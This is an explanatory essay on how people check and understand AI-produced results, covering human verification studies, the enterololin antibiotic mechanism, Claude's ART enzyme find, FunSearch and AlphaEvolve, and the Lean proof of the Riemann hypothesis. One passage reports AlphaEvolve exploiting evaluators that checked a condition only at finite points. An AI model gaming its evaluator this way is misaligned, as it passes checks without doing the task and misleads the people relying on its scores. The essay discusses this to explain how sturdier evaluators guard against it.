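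Better presentation can make explanations easier to check. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, showed 125 people solutions to school maths problems that could be checked using only what was on the page. Participants who read ordinary text correctly judged about 73.5 per cent of the solutions, taking 65 seconds per problem. Those who saw the same steps as a clickable diagram correctly judged 85.6 per cent, taking 58 seconds. Nine tenths of the solutions in the pool contained planted errors, so the study mostly measured how well people reject faulty solutions and provides little evidence of how often they would doubt a sound one. Participants also had to identify the faulty step, which they could not do through suspicion alone.

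### Sources, doubts and opposing arguments

One way to make an answer verifiable is to show the evidence for it. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, a design guide based on Fok and Weld's work, gives the example of answering "What is the capital of Lebanon?" with a sentence from Wikipedia that names Beirut. The guide also warns that such measures can backfire and recommends testing them with real users.

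In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. All of them could open the two documents behind the verdict. Some also saw reasons for the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain.

| What participants saw besides the documents | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all documents |
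|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty score only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The explanations didn't significantly change how much people relied on the system, but people who got one opened fewer documents. Participants could tell right verdicts from wrong ones much better than those in the exam study could, probably because of the documents. The experiment can't prove that, since every participant had them. Warren and colleagues had also told participants that the documents were reasonably reliable, whereas in ordinary use readers have to judge that themselves.

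Even experts can mistake a cited source for proof. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone and then see an AI system's answers with their sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported what the system had said, then gave their final answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

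| Physician's decision | At least one source seemed to support the system | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a wrong answer for the system's right one | 93 of 121 | 17 of 50 |
| Kept a right answer when the system was wrong | 8 of 23 | 23 of 25 |

The system was right far more often when a source seemed to support its answer, so the sources were a useful signal on average. But a wrong answer can also seem supported, because a textbook can correctly describe a disease that the patient doesn't have. The numbers for wrong answers are small, and physicians who already found a wrong answer plausible may have been quicker to see support for it in the sources, so the study doesn't prove that the sources changed anyone's mind.

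Stating uncertainty helps only if the system is less certain when it is wrong. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and students who saw these probabilities did no better than those who saw the answer alone. Zhu and colleagues found that rewriting a model's least confident answers to sound doubtful changed the score very little. The visual puzzles were more promising. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5 to 69.5 per cent if students had kept their own answer whenever the model's two leading options were within ten percentage points of each other, and had otherwise accepted the model's.

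The case for showing readers arguments on both sides is stronger, though the exam study alone is too small to establish that this helps. The arguments give readers a specific objection to check, and hearing both sides also helped people in the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues.

### Expertise, time and feedback

In the exam study, participants who said they knew the solution judged 80 per cent of answers correctly without an explanation, and none of the explanations improved on that. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem judged 47 per cent correctly without an explanation and 51 to 59 per cent with one. Participants who thought they could solve it given time gained most from seeing arguments on both sides, which raised their score from 47 to 64 per cent. An expert checking a new result is probably often in this last position, able to follow the field but not to settle the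 hard step at once.

Many readers in these studies barely look at explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed 283 people's predictions of which students would drop out of university. In 44.8 per cent of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on their final decision after seeing the AI system's advice. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87 per cent of the participants who saw that explanation did not follow the instruction. They had some reason not to read closely, because the system had just agreed with them on the easiest case in the set, and people who took longer were no more accurate overall. Participants took about half as long when the system agreed with them, so they would pay the least attention to errors they shared with it.

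People's accounts of their own habits are more reassuring. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. But in earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked on the links they were given.

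Experts who judge proofs work very differently from participants in online studies. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 evaluators with advanced training spent more than 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs. Each marked where the errors were. Where possible, two evaluators worked on the same problem, and a third settled disagreements. Experts can also use checks that the exam participants lacked, such as opening a cited paper. The low rejection rates from online studies therefore don't measure how often a careful referee misses an error.

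The difference between agreeing with an answer and telling whether it is right probably applies to experts judging new results, since the physicians showed it within their own specialty. These experts probably also need something to check. But no experiment here measured how often experts accept right results and reject wrong ones when the results are new. Such an experiment would need a different design, because researchers can remove the explanation from an exam answer but can't remove the argument from a proof. They could, for example, compare the same proof with and without a guide to its hardest steps or a list of possible objections.

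Experts judging new results also lack feedback, which made a large difference in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants discussed science and logic questions with an AI assistant that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently helpful assistant persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the wrong one 48 per cent. Experts may wait years to learn whether a new theorem is true or a proposed drug works, unless a formal proof or an experiment settles it sooner.

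## Explanations that only an experiment can test

In the mid-nineteenth century, London built sewers largely to carry away bad smells, which many officials believed caused cholera. The sewers helped because they kept sewage out of the drinking water. The officials' solution worked, but their explanation for it was false and would have led them to trust polluted water that didn't smell.

A valid proof can't fail like this, because its steps themselves establish the theorem. A calculation in theoretical physics follows from stated assumptions, so another physicist can redo it. But rereading an explanation of how a drug kills bacteria can't show whether the explanation is correct. AI systems can also propose such explanations faster than laboratories can test them. The agents run by Gusev and Bernal Neira produced results in five theoretical fields, but in a sixth field the agents proposed laboratory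 experiments that nobody had yet tried.

### Testing the reason separately from the result

A *mechanism* is the chain of causes that is supposed to produce an effect. To test one, researchers state it precisely enough that it could be shown false, and derive a prediction that rival mechanisms don't imply. They then change a link in the chain and compare the result with the prediction.

John Snow's study of the 1854 cholera epidemic shows how such a test works. If bad air caused cholera, neighbours should have died at similar rates whoever supplied their water, but if polluted water caused it, death rates should have differed by supplier. Two companies served the same streets in south London, and one of them had moved its intake to a cleaner stretch of the Thames two years earlier. Snow found 37 deaths per 10,000 houses among that company's customers and 315 among the other's.

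How much a result supports a mechanism over a rival depends on the ratio

P(result, if the mechanism is right) / P(result, if the rival is right).

The ratio is very large for Snow's figures but close to 1 for the fall in cholera after London built its sewers, because both theories predicted that fall. Similarly, seeing a drug work a second time gives little evidence about how it works, since every proposed mechanism predicts that it will work again.

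### How enterololin kills bacteria

In 2023, Jonathan Stokes's laboratory at McMaster University in Canada screened about 10,000 compounds against a strain of *E. coli* that causes severe gut infections. According to Nature's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance*, only one passed all the filters. The researchers named it enterololin. They knew it stopped the bacteria from growing but did not know how.

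Stokes turned to colleagues at MIT who had built DiffDock, an AI model that predicts how a small molecule fits into the pockets of a protein. The model starts from a rough guess at the molecule's position and refines that guess repeatedly. According to *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD* (Dillon, 2025), DiffDock took 100 seconds to predict that enterololin binds to a group of proteins called LolCDE.

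DiffDock predicted only the first step of the mechanism, the drug binding to LolCDE. Biologists already knew what LolCDE does. *E. coli* has an inner and an outer membrane, and it builds the outer one with the help of lipoproteins, proteins with a fatty anchor. LolCDE pulls lipoproteins out of the inner membrane and passes them to a carrier that takes them to the outer one. If a drug blocks LolCDE, the cell can't maintain its outer membrane, and the lipoproteins that build up in the inner one can also be toxic.

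Enterololin might instead act on a different protein, attack several targets at once or damage the cell in some way unrelated to lipoproteins. The table sets out the experiments relevant to these rival explanations, drawn from MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* and from *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* (Gartrell, Trigler and colleagues, 2026).

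| Experiment | Prediction if the drug blocks LolCDE | Result | Rival it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow bacteria with the drug until resistant ones appear, then read their DNA | Mutations in the genes for LolCDE | Mutations in LolC or LolE, two of its parts | The drug acts on an unrelated protein |
| Count how often resistance arises | About as often as for other drugs with a single target | In one cell per 10 million to 100 million, a similar rate | The drug has several targets, so a cell would need several mutations |
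| Measure which genes switch on or off when the drug is present | Signs of trouble with lipoprotein transport | Such signs | The damage has nothing to do with lipoproteins |
| Use the gene-targeting tool CRISPR to make cells produce less LolCDE | Trouble in the same pathways | Trouble in the same pathways | LolCDE has no part in the effect |

The resistant bacteria are probably the best evidence. *E. coli* has more than 4,000 genes, and a mutation in any of them could have turned up, so the researchers couldn't get the predicted answer just by looking where they expected it. But a mutation can also protect a cell indirectly, so reducing LolCDE itself is a useful additional test. The gene activity is weaker evidence, since other membrane damage might cause similar changes.

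The researchers ran a further experiment to find out whether enterololin was weak against ordinary *E. coli* because it bound its target poorly or because too little of it got into the cell. In a strain with a leaky outer membrane and defective pumps for expelling drugs, 1,024 times less enterololin was enough. SPR741, a compound that disrupts the outer membrane, made a strain from a patient just as sensitive. Enterololin therefore works well once it is inside the cell, and chemists can concentrate on getting it there.

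None of these experiments shows enterololin binding to LolCDE. William Wuest, who co-wrote the review by Gartrell and colleagues, and other researchers used a more direct test on fendiline, an older heart drug that affects the same transport system in another bacterium. They made a version of fendiline that bonds to nearby proteins under light, then isolated the proteins it had bonded to. The results pointed to LolF, that species' counterpart of LolC and LolE.

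Accounts also differ on how much the AI model contributed. Dillon and MIT CSAIL say DiffDock identified the target. Gartrell and colleagues write that the team used docking to test an existing hypothesis about the Lol system, which Stokes's group had identified in 2023 as the target of another antibiotic, abaucin. The difference matters for judging DiffDock because picking LolCDE out of many proteins is a much riskier prediction than finding a good fit in a protein researchers already suspected. The laboratory evidence for the mechanism is equally strong either way.

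### An enzyme system with no known function

The enzyme system that Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* is at a much earlier stage. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents narrowed more than 200,000 of these enzymes to 3,500 candidates and then to 20, which they wrote up for people to read.

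One agent found a long row of evenly spaced repeats in the raw DNA next to the gene for an enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. It compared the repeats with known families, counted them, searched the literature and submitted the find for human review (张, 2026, *总编辑圈点丨人类仅给出高层检索方向，AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*). Anthropic called the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene whose role is unknown, and the array of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long.

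Anthropic's scientists then tested whether the array does anything. When such a virus infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the array produced a set of distinct short RNA molecules. This is evidence against the repeats being inert leftovers, but it doesn't show what the RNAs are for. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* says the pattern suggests a system "directed by a repertoire of distinct RNAs". Nobody has yet reported an experiment that tests this proposed mechanism against alternatives. One such experiment would be to change one of the RNAs. This should change the enzyme's target if the RNAs guide the enzyme to it, but should change only the copy the enzyme makes if they are just templates.

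CRISPR shows how long this can take. Researchers in Japan noticed its odd repeats in 1987. In 2007, scientists at the food company Danisco and their colleagues added short stretches of viral DNA between the repeats in one bacterium, which made it resistant to the matching virus. When they removed the stretches, the resistance disappeared. Before that experiment, the repeats had several possible explanations, as ART's do now. ART's resemblance to CRISPR is a good reason to test whether RNA guides ART, but it is weak evidence that RNA does, and no evidence that ART can edit genes.

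Yoon and colleagues posted a preprint on 11 October. Anthropic updated its announcement on 28 October, but the summary still described the function as unknown.

### Whether Claude found it independently

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says unpublished work there had already described the system. "It is essentially the same finding," Mestre told CNN, according to Recul. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) reports that Mestre had kept drafts of a dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account, and told The New York Times about working on the system for four years. Mestre does not allege deliberate copying and says there is no way to demonstrate it. Mestre thinks it more likely that the search drew on more existing knowledge and human guidance than the words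 "autonomous discovery" imply.

Anthropic says that its staff contributed only the initial prompt and the later laboratory work. In September it also said that Claude does not train on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them, according to a New York Times report published in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). As further evidence, Yoon and colleagues point to the agents' transcripts, which show Claude recognising the repeats while reading the DNA. They trace this recognition to internal signals in Claude Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA.

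That evidence makes it more plausible that Claude noticed the array in the data it was examining. But something Claude had learned earlier may still have drawn it to this enzyme family, and a transcript might not mention that influence. Repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre began sharing drafts would help. If that model also picked out ART, Claude would not have needed the drafts. If it didn't, the result would be hard to interpret, because an older model might be worse at the task.

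Dated drafts could settle whether Mestre's group saw the pattern first, if Mestre published them. How much people steered the search depends on the prompt and the choices made before it, and Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. None of this affects what ART does. If two groups did find the same array independently, that is a small additional reason to think the pattern is real.

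### Programs that people can read

When the solution is a program, the experiment can take less than a second. In *Nature* in 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes a short program and an automatic evaluator runs and scores it. The best programs go back into the model's prompt as examples to improve on, and the cycle repeats. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, extends the method to longer and more varied code. Both systems select programs by their scores, regardless of what the model may have written about why they should work.

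One of the problems FunSearch worked on resembles the card game Set. Each card has four features with three options each, and three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. The largest collection of cards that contains no set has 20 of the 81 cards. For cards with eight features, FunSearch found a program that builds a collection of 512 with no set, up from the previous record of 496. A computer can confirm that the collection contains no set by checking every trio.

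The researchers also found a symmetry by reading the code for a related problem, which they used to build collections for very large numbers of features. A successful program treated 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and rotating the positions within a group made no difference. They then searched only for solutions with this kind of symmetry, which left far fewer possibilities, and found better solutions. This raised the lower bound on the long-run growth of the largest collection from a factor of 2.2180 to 2.2202 for each added feature. The improvement supports their reading of the program, because a pattern that had appeared only by accident would probably not have helped elsewhere.

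A high score can also come from a flaw in the evaluator. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner report that AlphaEvolve exploited evaluators whose checks were too weak. In some problems, a function had to satisfy a condition such as being positive everywhere, but the evaluator checked only a finite set of points. For example, *x*² − *x* + 0.1 is positive at every whole number but equals −0.15 at ½, so an evaluator that checked only whole numbers would accept it. People who read the program may notice the error, but it is safer to make the evaluator prove that the condition also holds between the points.

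### When a prediction is enough

Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, but researchers still debate how they work. Long experience shows which doses are safe for which patients, and an anaesthetist watches each patient for signs of trouble. People usually don't need an explanation to act on an accurate prediction if the new case resembles those already tested and they can catch a mistake before it does serious harm.

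People can also do without a full explanation when they can test each proposal before relying on it. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 targets, and more than 20 per cent of the designs worked. A laboratory can make the designs, keep those that bind and discard the rest without knowing why any of them failed. But the success rate ranged from 90 per cent for one target to zero for another, so the average is a poor guide to the result for a new target. An explanation of the failures might show in advance whether a new target is worth attempting.

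Understanding how a solution works becomes more important when conditions change. Google uses a short program found by AlphaEvolve to assign jobs to machines in its data centres, and reports that the program recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. The evaluator could test the program only on workloads that someone supplied. Google's engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because they could read it, which makes it easier to predict how the program will handle a new kind of workload and to fix it if it fails.

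Dillon reports that knowing a drug's mechanism helps researchers confirm safety, choose doses and improve the molecule, and helps regulators decide whether people can take it. Stokes says a thorough mechanism study can take two years and cost about $2 million, while enterololin's took six months and cost $60,000. The comparison is with a typical project, and the group's earlier work on the Lol system may also have saved time.

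Knowing the mechanism has already helped researchers correct a prediction about enterololin. Its discoverers described it as a narrow-spectrum drug that attacks only one family of bacteria, which includes *E. coli*. Gartrell and colleagues point out that, combined with SPR741, it also had moderate activity against *Serratia marcescens*, which belongs to a different family but has its own version of LolCDE. They conclude that the drug's range probably depends much more on how closely a bacterium's transport proteins resemble those of *E. coli* than on its family. To find out which helpful gut bacteria the drug might harm, researchers can therefore compare those proteins first and then test the species most likely to be affected.

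## From a correct proof to one that people understand

Once the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the Riemann proof, mathematicians could safely use the theorem. But they had about 17 million lines of code and no paper explaining the ideas in it. Jay reports that only one of the more than 175,000 files contained comments. A few days later, Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

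What remained was *digestion*, the work of rewriting, simplifying and placing a result until other people understand it and can use it.

### Shortening the Riemann proof

Volunteers first tried to delete code that the final theorems never used. According to Jay, a project called rh-trim did this with automatic tools, but it cut at most about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled. The project also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest develops the mathematics it relies on, including many established theories missing from Mathlib.

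Deleting unused code doesn't help much when a proof is longer than necessary but uses every part. Suppose someone proves the same fact separately for 500 numbers and a later step uses all 500 results. None of that code is unused, although one general lemma could replace it all. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files, shows that every file except the last is imported by at least one other file.

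Sernau and colleagues therefore rewrote the proof with Claude and released two editions.

| | Original | Readable edition | Compact edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 17 million | About 300,000 | About 76,000 |
| Files | 175,187 | 801 | 794 |
| Purpose | First complete proof | Clear structure, with notes and a guide for readers | Fewest lines |

The original proof took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine. The shortened proof takes one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer that already has Mathlib, which lets many more people check it. But the shortest version isn't the easiest to understand. The readable edition has about four times as much code, and its notes and blank lines bring it to 477,000 lines.

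The reported figure of 250,000 pages for a written version of the original was a joke. According to 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), Alpöge explained on 24 November that mathematicians were supposed to see the humour in it, and apologised. Landymore quotes Alpöge as having decided to "lengthmaxx", or make the text as long as possible, since it would be unreadable anyway. Landymore puts the real length at 60,000 pages but gives no source. Jay estimated that the compact edition would fill fewer than 1,300 pages by scaling down the joke figure, so that estimate is no more reliable.

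### How the argument works

The outline of the proof is already fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online guide, divides it into one hard estimate and two steps that number theorists understand well. The estimate concerns a sum over the powers of primes, minus its expected size:

*G*(*y*) = Σ Λ(*n*)(*y*/*n* − 1) − *y* log *y* + (1 + γ)*y*.

The sum covers the whole numbers *n* up to *y*. Λ(*n*) is log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise. γ is Euler's constant. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, *G*(*y*) stays within about 0.046√*y* of log 2π, which is about 46 when *y* = 1,000,000.

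A zero of the zeta function with real part β adds a wave to *G* whose height grows like *y* to the power β. When *y* is a million, √*y* is 1,000, but *y* to the power 0.75 is about 31,600. A zero with a real part above ½ would therefore eventually make *G* far too large. Since the wave rises as well as falls, an upper limit on *G* is enough to rule out such a zero.

The proof has three steps:

1. **An upper limit.** Certain combinations of these sums stay below *x* to the power ½ + 9ε throughout long stretches of numbers, from *Y* to *Y* to the power 1.5. Here ε can be as small as one likes, and there are suitable values of *Y* as large as one likes.
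2. **No zeros to the right.** A zero with a real part above ½ would break this limit somewhere in those stretches.
3. **No zeros to the left.** Apart from the known exceptions, the zeros come in pairs, *s* and 1 − *s*. A zero to the left of ½ would have a partner to the right, and step 2 has ruled those out.

Volunteers used Lean to check the second and third steps separately, taking the upper limit as an assumption. A reader can therefore study these steps without first understanding the hard part.

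The first step is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 to count the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, several times over. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if every solution is a root ten times over, there are at most 100 solutions. For ordinary whole numbers, nobody had a good substitute for a repeated root, which would require something like differentiating a number. The new proof gets a similar effect from a chain of about √*x* *theta lifts*, a length Claude suggested. Theta lifts are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another.

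This is enough to show a number theorist where the idea comes from, but not nearly enough to reconstruct the proof. The most detailed attempt to fill in the rest is a draft guide by Rubinstein, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It grew from 164 pages on the day after the release to 265 the next day. The guide shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality and works through the simplest case in full. But it reduces the main inequality to thirteen further statements and proves none of them outright, so readers still depend on the Lean code for the hardest part.

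McBurnett writes that no human has read all 17 million lines. Even Alpöge released the proof before mastering all the mathematics around it, and plans to write a proper account. The interactive map uses software to guess each file's field of mathematics, and these guesses match a language model's classifications only about half the time.

Mathematicians want an explanation of the proof. On 1 December, hundreds of them crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Thorne is an expert on Galois representations and automorphic forms, which are among the tools used in the proof's first step.

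### A counterexample explained on the same day

People understood the counterexample to Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture much sooner. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its models had found it, and outside mathematicians published a digested version of the proof for human readers the same day. They also gave background on the problem and explained why the result matters.

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid does well. For example, 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 is a sum of two squares in four ways:

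4² + 33² = 9² + 32² = 12² + 31² = 23² + 24² = 1,105.

Counting both orders and all directions, each point deep inside a large grid has 32 others at a distance of √1,105, and shrinking the grid makes that distance 1. Multiplying 1,105 by another suitable prime doubles the number of neighbours but requires a larger grid. This method gives slightly more than *n* pairs at distance 1 among *n* points. Erdős conjectured that for large *n*, no arrangement could reach *n* raised to any fixed power above 1.

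The doubling comes from a choice between two factors. If *i* is the square root of −1, then 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and 13 and 17 split in the same way. The model replaced the number system containing 2 + *i* with larger ones in which many small primes split at once. A theory from the 1960s shows that suitable systems exist. The resulting arrangements exceed Erdős's limit. The model's proof didn't give a value for the power, but Will Sawin then showed that 1.014 works.

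A reader who follows this explanation learns that the conjecture is false and could also try the same replacement in other problems where a grid was the best known arrangement. Sawin's result also shows that understanding a proof can help people improve it.

The two proofs are hard to compare. The unit distance argument was much shorter and written in prose, and the mathematicians who explained it had seen it before the announcement. Mathematicians also understood it before it was fully formalised, since the Lean version that Buzzard read assumed a deep theorem. With the Riemann proof, the complete formal check came first.

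### Tao's five stages

Tao argues that mathematicians have treated solving problems as their goal when it is only the first of five stages:

1. Find a proof.
2. Verify that it is correct.
3. Explain it clearly.
4. Have other mathematicians digest and accept it.
5. Make it part of the standard theory of the field.

By early December 2026, the Riemann proof had completed the second stage and was partway through the third. The unit distance proof reached the third stage on the day it was announced.

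In the last stage, a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof", stated as generally as it should be, and connected to related results. This can take decades. In 1896, Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved the prime number theorem, which describes roughly how many primes there are up to a given size. In 1980, Donald Newman published a proof short enough to fit in a few pages of a textbook. Tao considers this stage the most valuable, and points out that AI models learned from the theories it produced.

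Tao expects AI to create a backlog at every stage, with proofs arriving faster than people can verify them and verified proofs arriving faster than people can write readable accounts of them. He would therefore give less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for explaining and refereeing results.

Models can help write those accounts, but better prose doesn't always teach more. The signs of difficulty that help a referee, such as an unusually careful lemma, also help a learner. Tao distinguishes them from typos and poor organisation, which only get in the way, and warns that a text with neither kind of difficulty may be "easy to read and hard to learn from". Tao's example is a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which Tao covered in frustrated notes when younger. Tao learned how Bourgain thought by working through such papers, and later sought them out.

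This is a reason to mark the difficult steps clearly, not to write badly. Tao also wants authors to describe their false starts, which current AI tools rarely do. But a developer may have records of a model's failed attempts, which could show where it got stuck. People might find different steps hard, so an expert would still have to decide what to emphasise.

### How machine proofs differ from human ones

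One measurable difference is how much a proof reuses its own parts. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of formal proofs with Mathlib. A proof with repeated pieces would be shorter if its author proved each piece once and then reused it, and the study measures how much of that possible reduction the author achieved.

Suppose a proof would take 1,000 steps with no reuse and 200 with as much reuse as possible, a possible saving of 800 steps. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31 per cent of the possible saving, which would leave 752 steps in this example. Mathlib's achieved 73 per cent, which would leave 416. Among proofs that don't call automatic tools, the figures were 55 per cent for OpenAI's and 86 per cent for Mathlib's.

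Aryal found that 40 per cent of OpenAI's proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13 per cent of Mathlib's. A claim that doesn't shorten a proof may still help a reader by naming an important step, so these figures measure economy rather than clarity. Total length is less informative, since OpenAI's proofs are longer mainly because they use more automation.

Mathlib is also a demanding standard, because its contributors edit proofs so that other people can reuse them. OpenAI's proofs are closer to first drafts, and some of the gap probably reflects this difference in editing. Claude's part in rewriting the Riemann proof shows that a model can help shorten a first draft drastically.

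In a second study, *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed some of these differences by having three models prove the same theorems as Euclid, all 465 propositions in the *Elements*. For each proposition, a model could cite only Euclid's definitions and assumptions and the propositions before it. They compared the models' citations with those in Thomas Heath's English edition.

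They measured the overlap between two proofs as

number of sources that both cite / number of sources that at least one cites.

A proof that cites A, B and C and one that cites B, C and D share two of four sources, an overlap of 0.5. Three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had an average overlap of 0.68 with one another but 0.37 with Heath. Other models' runs were also generally closer to the Claude runs than to Heath.

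About 40 per cent of the models' citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13 per cent of Heath's. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". Where a person would cite an established theorem, the models more often cited what that theorem depends on.

| Author | Average words per proof | Proofs that took a different route from Heath's |
|---|---|---|
| Heath's Euclid | 314 | – |
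| Claude Opus 4.6 | 568 | 27.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 702 | 7.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 375 | 34.6% |

Most of the difference in citations comes from the level of detail rather than from new ideas. About 68 per cent of the Opus proofs made the same argument as Heath's but cited sources in more or less detail, for example by naming a definition that Heath left unstated. The models were told to list everything they used, which may have encouraged this, although Li and colleagues found the same style with other prompts. The models had very probably been trained on Euclid, so the study may understate how differently they would prove something new. Different routes were more common for harder propositions, with their share rising from 10 per cent where Heath's proof was shortest to 69 per cent where it was longest.

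A proof from basic assumptions suits a reader who doesn't know the later theorems. It is less useful to an expert, who wants to know which known result the proof mainly relies on and what is new.

### Must people understand a proof?

De Toffoli and Duede think such differences affect whether an argument counts as a proof at all. In their view, a proof gives each reader a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because the reader can in principle check every step. They argue that proofs have needed to be intelligible and shareable to do this. Mathematicians can't read 17 million lines of code, so it seems they have to trust someone else.

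But they don't have to trust Alpöge or Anthropic. Anyone with a large enough computer can run several independent kernels on the code and look up any step that seems doubtful. They do have to trust programs, much as people trust a calculator to multiply two large numbers. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that this shows people that each step is valid without giving them the reasons as a whole. That is true, but the theorem can be correct even if people don't understand why. When Buzzard says that nobody knows why the theorem is true, he assumes that it is true.

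Mathematicians faced this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by using a computer to check more cases than anyone could check by hand. Some philosophers objected that this changed what a proof was. Mathematicians came to accept the theorem, but many still wanted a proof that explained why it was true.

The opposite problem also occurred with the same theorem. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that people could read, share and learn from, but 11 years later Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Kempe's method was still valuable, and Appel and Haken built on it. His work gave people insight despite the mistake, unlike the Riemann code, which gave them a correct proof but very little insight. Treating correctness and understanding as separate achievements is clearer than requiring both before calling something a proof.

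De Toffoli and Duede are still right that mathematicians lose something if they stop once a result is verified. They admit that ordinary proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, which mathematicians find by discussing one another's work. People who can't follow a proof can't take part in that discussion or easily adapt the proof to a new problem.

### Teaching people what a machine has found

One way to test whether people have understood a machine's idea is to see whether they get better at something. In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning:

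- **Weak:** the machine uses data to improve its own performance.
- **Strong:** it can also state what it has learned in explicit symbols.
- **Ultra-strong:** its statement also teaches people, so that they perform better than they would after studying the data alone.

The Lean code for the Riemann proof is explicit in every detail, but so far there is little sign that reading it makes anyone better at number theory. Meeting Michie's third standard is harder than getting people to say an explanation is clear, because the standard measures what they can do afterwards. It also compares them with people who studied the data alone, which matters because people often improve through practice.

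In 2018 Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues found a case where machine-written rules met this standard. Their participants couldn't work out a certain relation from examples, but could apply it correctly after reading a definition that a program had learned. Lun Ai and colleagues showed in 2021 that such rules can also do harm. In a simple two-player game, people who studied rules did better than those who learned alone if the rules were short enough to work through, but worse if the rules were too complex.

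Ai and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with explanations written by language models. A program first learned a strategy as logical rules, and a language model then turned the rules into ordinary English. AI judges rated these explanations above both the fixed templates of earlier studies and explanations that a model wrote without the rules, and people checked the ratings. But as in the study of exam questions, high ratings didn't show that the explanations helped. When participants used them to learn a strategy in three related tasks, their performance didn't improve significantly. Ai and colleagues suggest that the long answers overwhelmed people on fairly simple problems.

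The best example of experts learning from a machine comes from chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that grandmasters might not know.

They compared positions that arise when AlphaZero follows its preferred plan with positions from plans that it rejects. Each position produces a list of activations, *z*. The researchers searched for a list of weights, *v*, for which

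*v* · *z*(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

across many such pairs. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If a few weights are enough to separate the two kinds of plan, they may represent a concept that AlphaZero uses to choose between them. The method doesn't give the concept a name.

Most candidates found this way wouldn't be worth a grandmaster's time, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They first trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They also removed concepts that already seemed to appear in human games.

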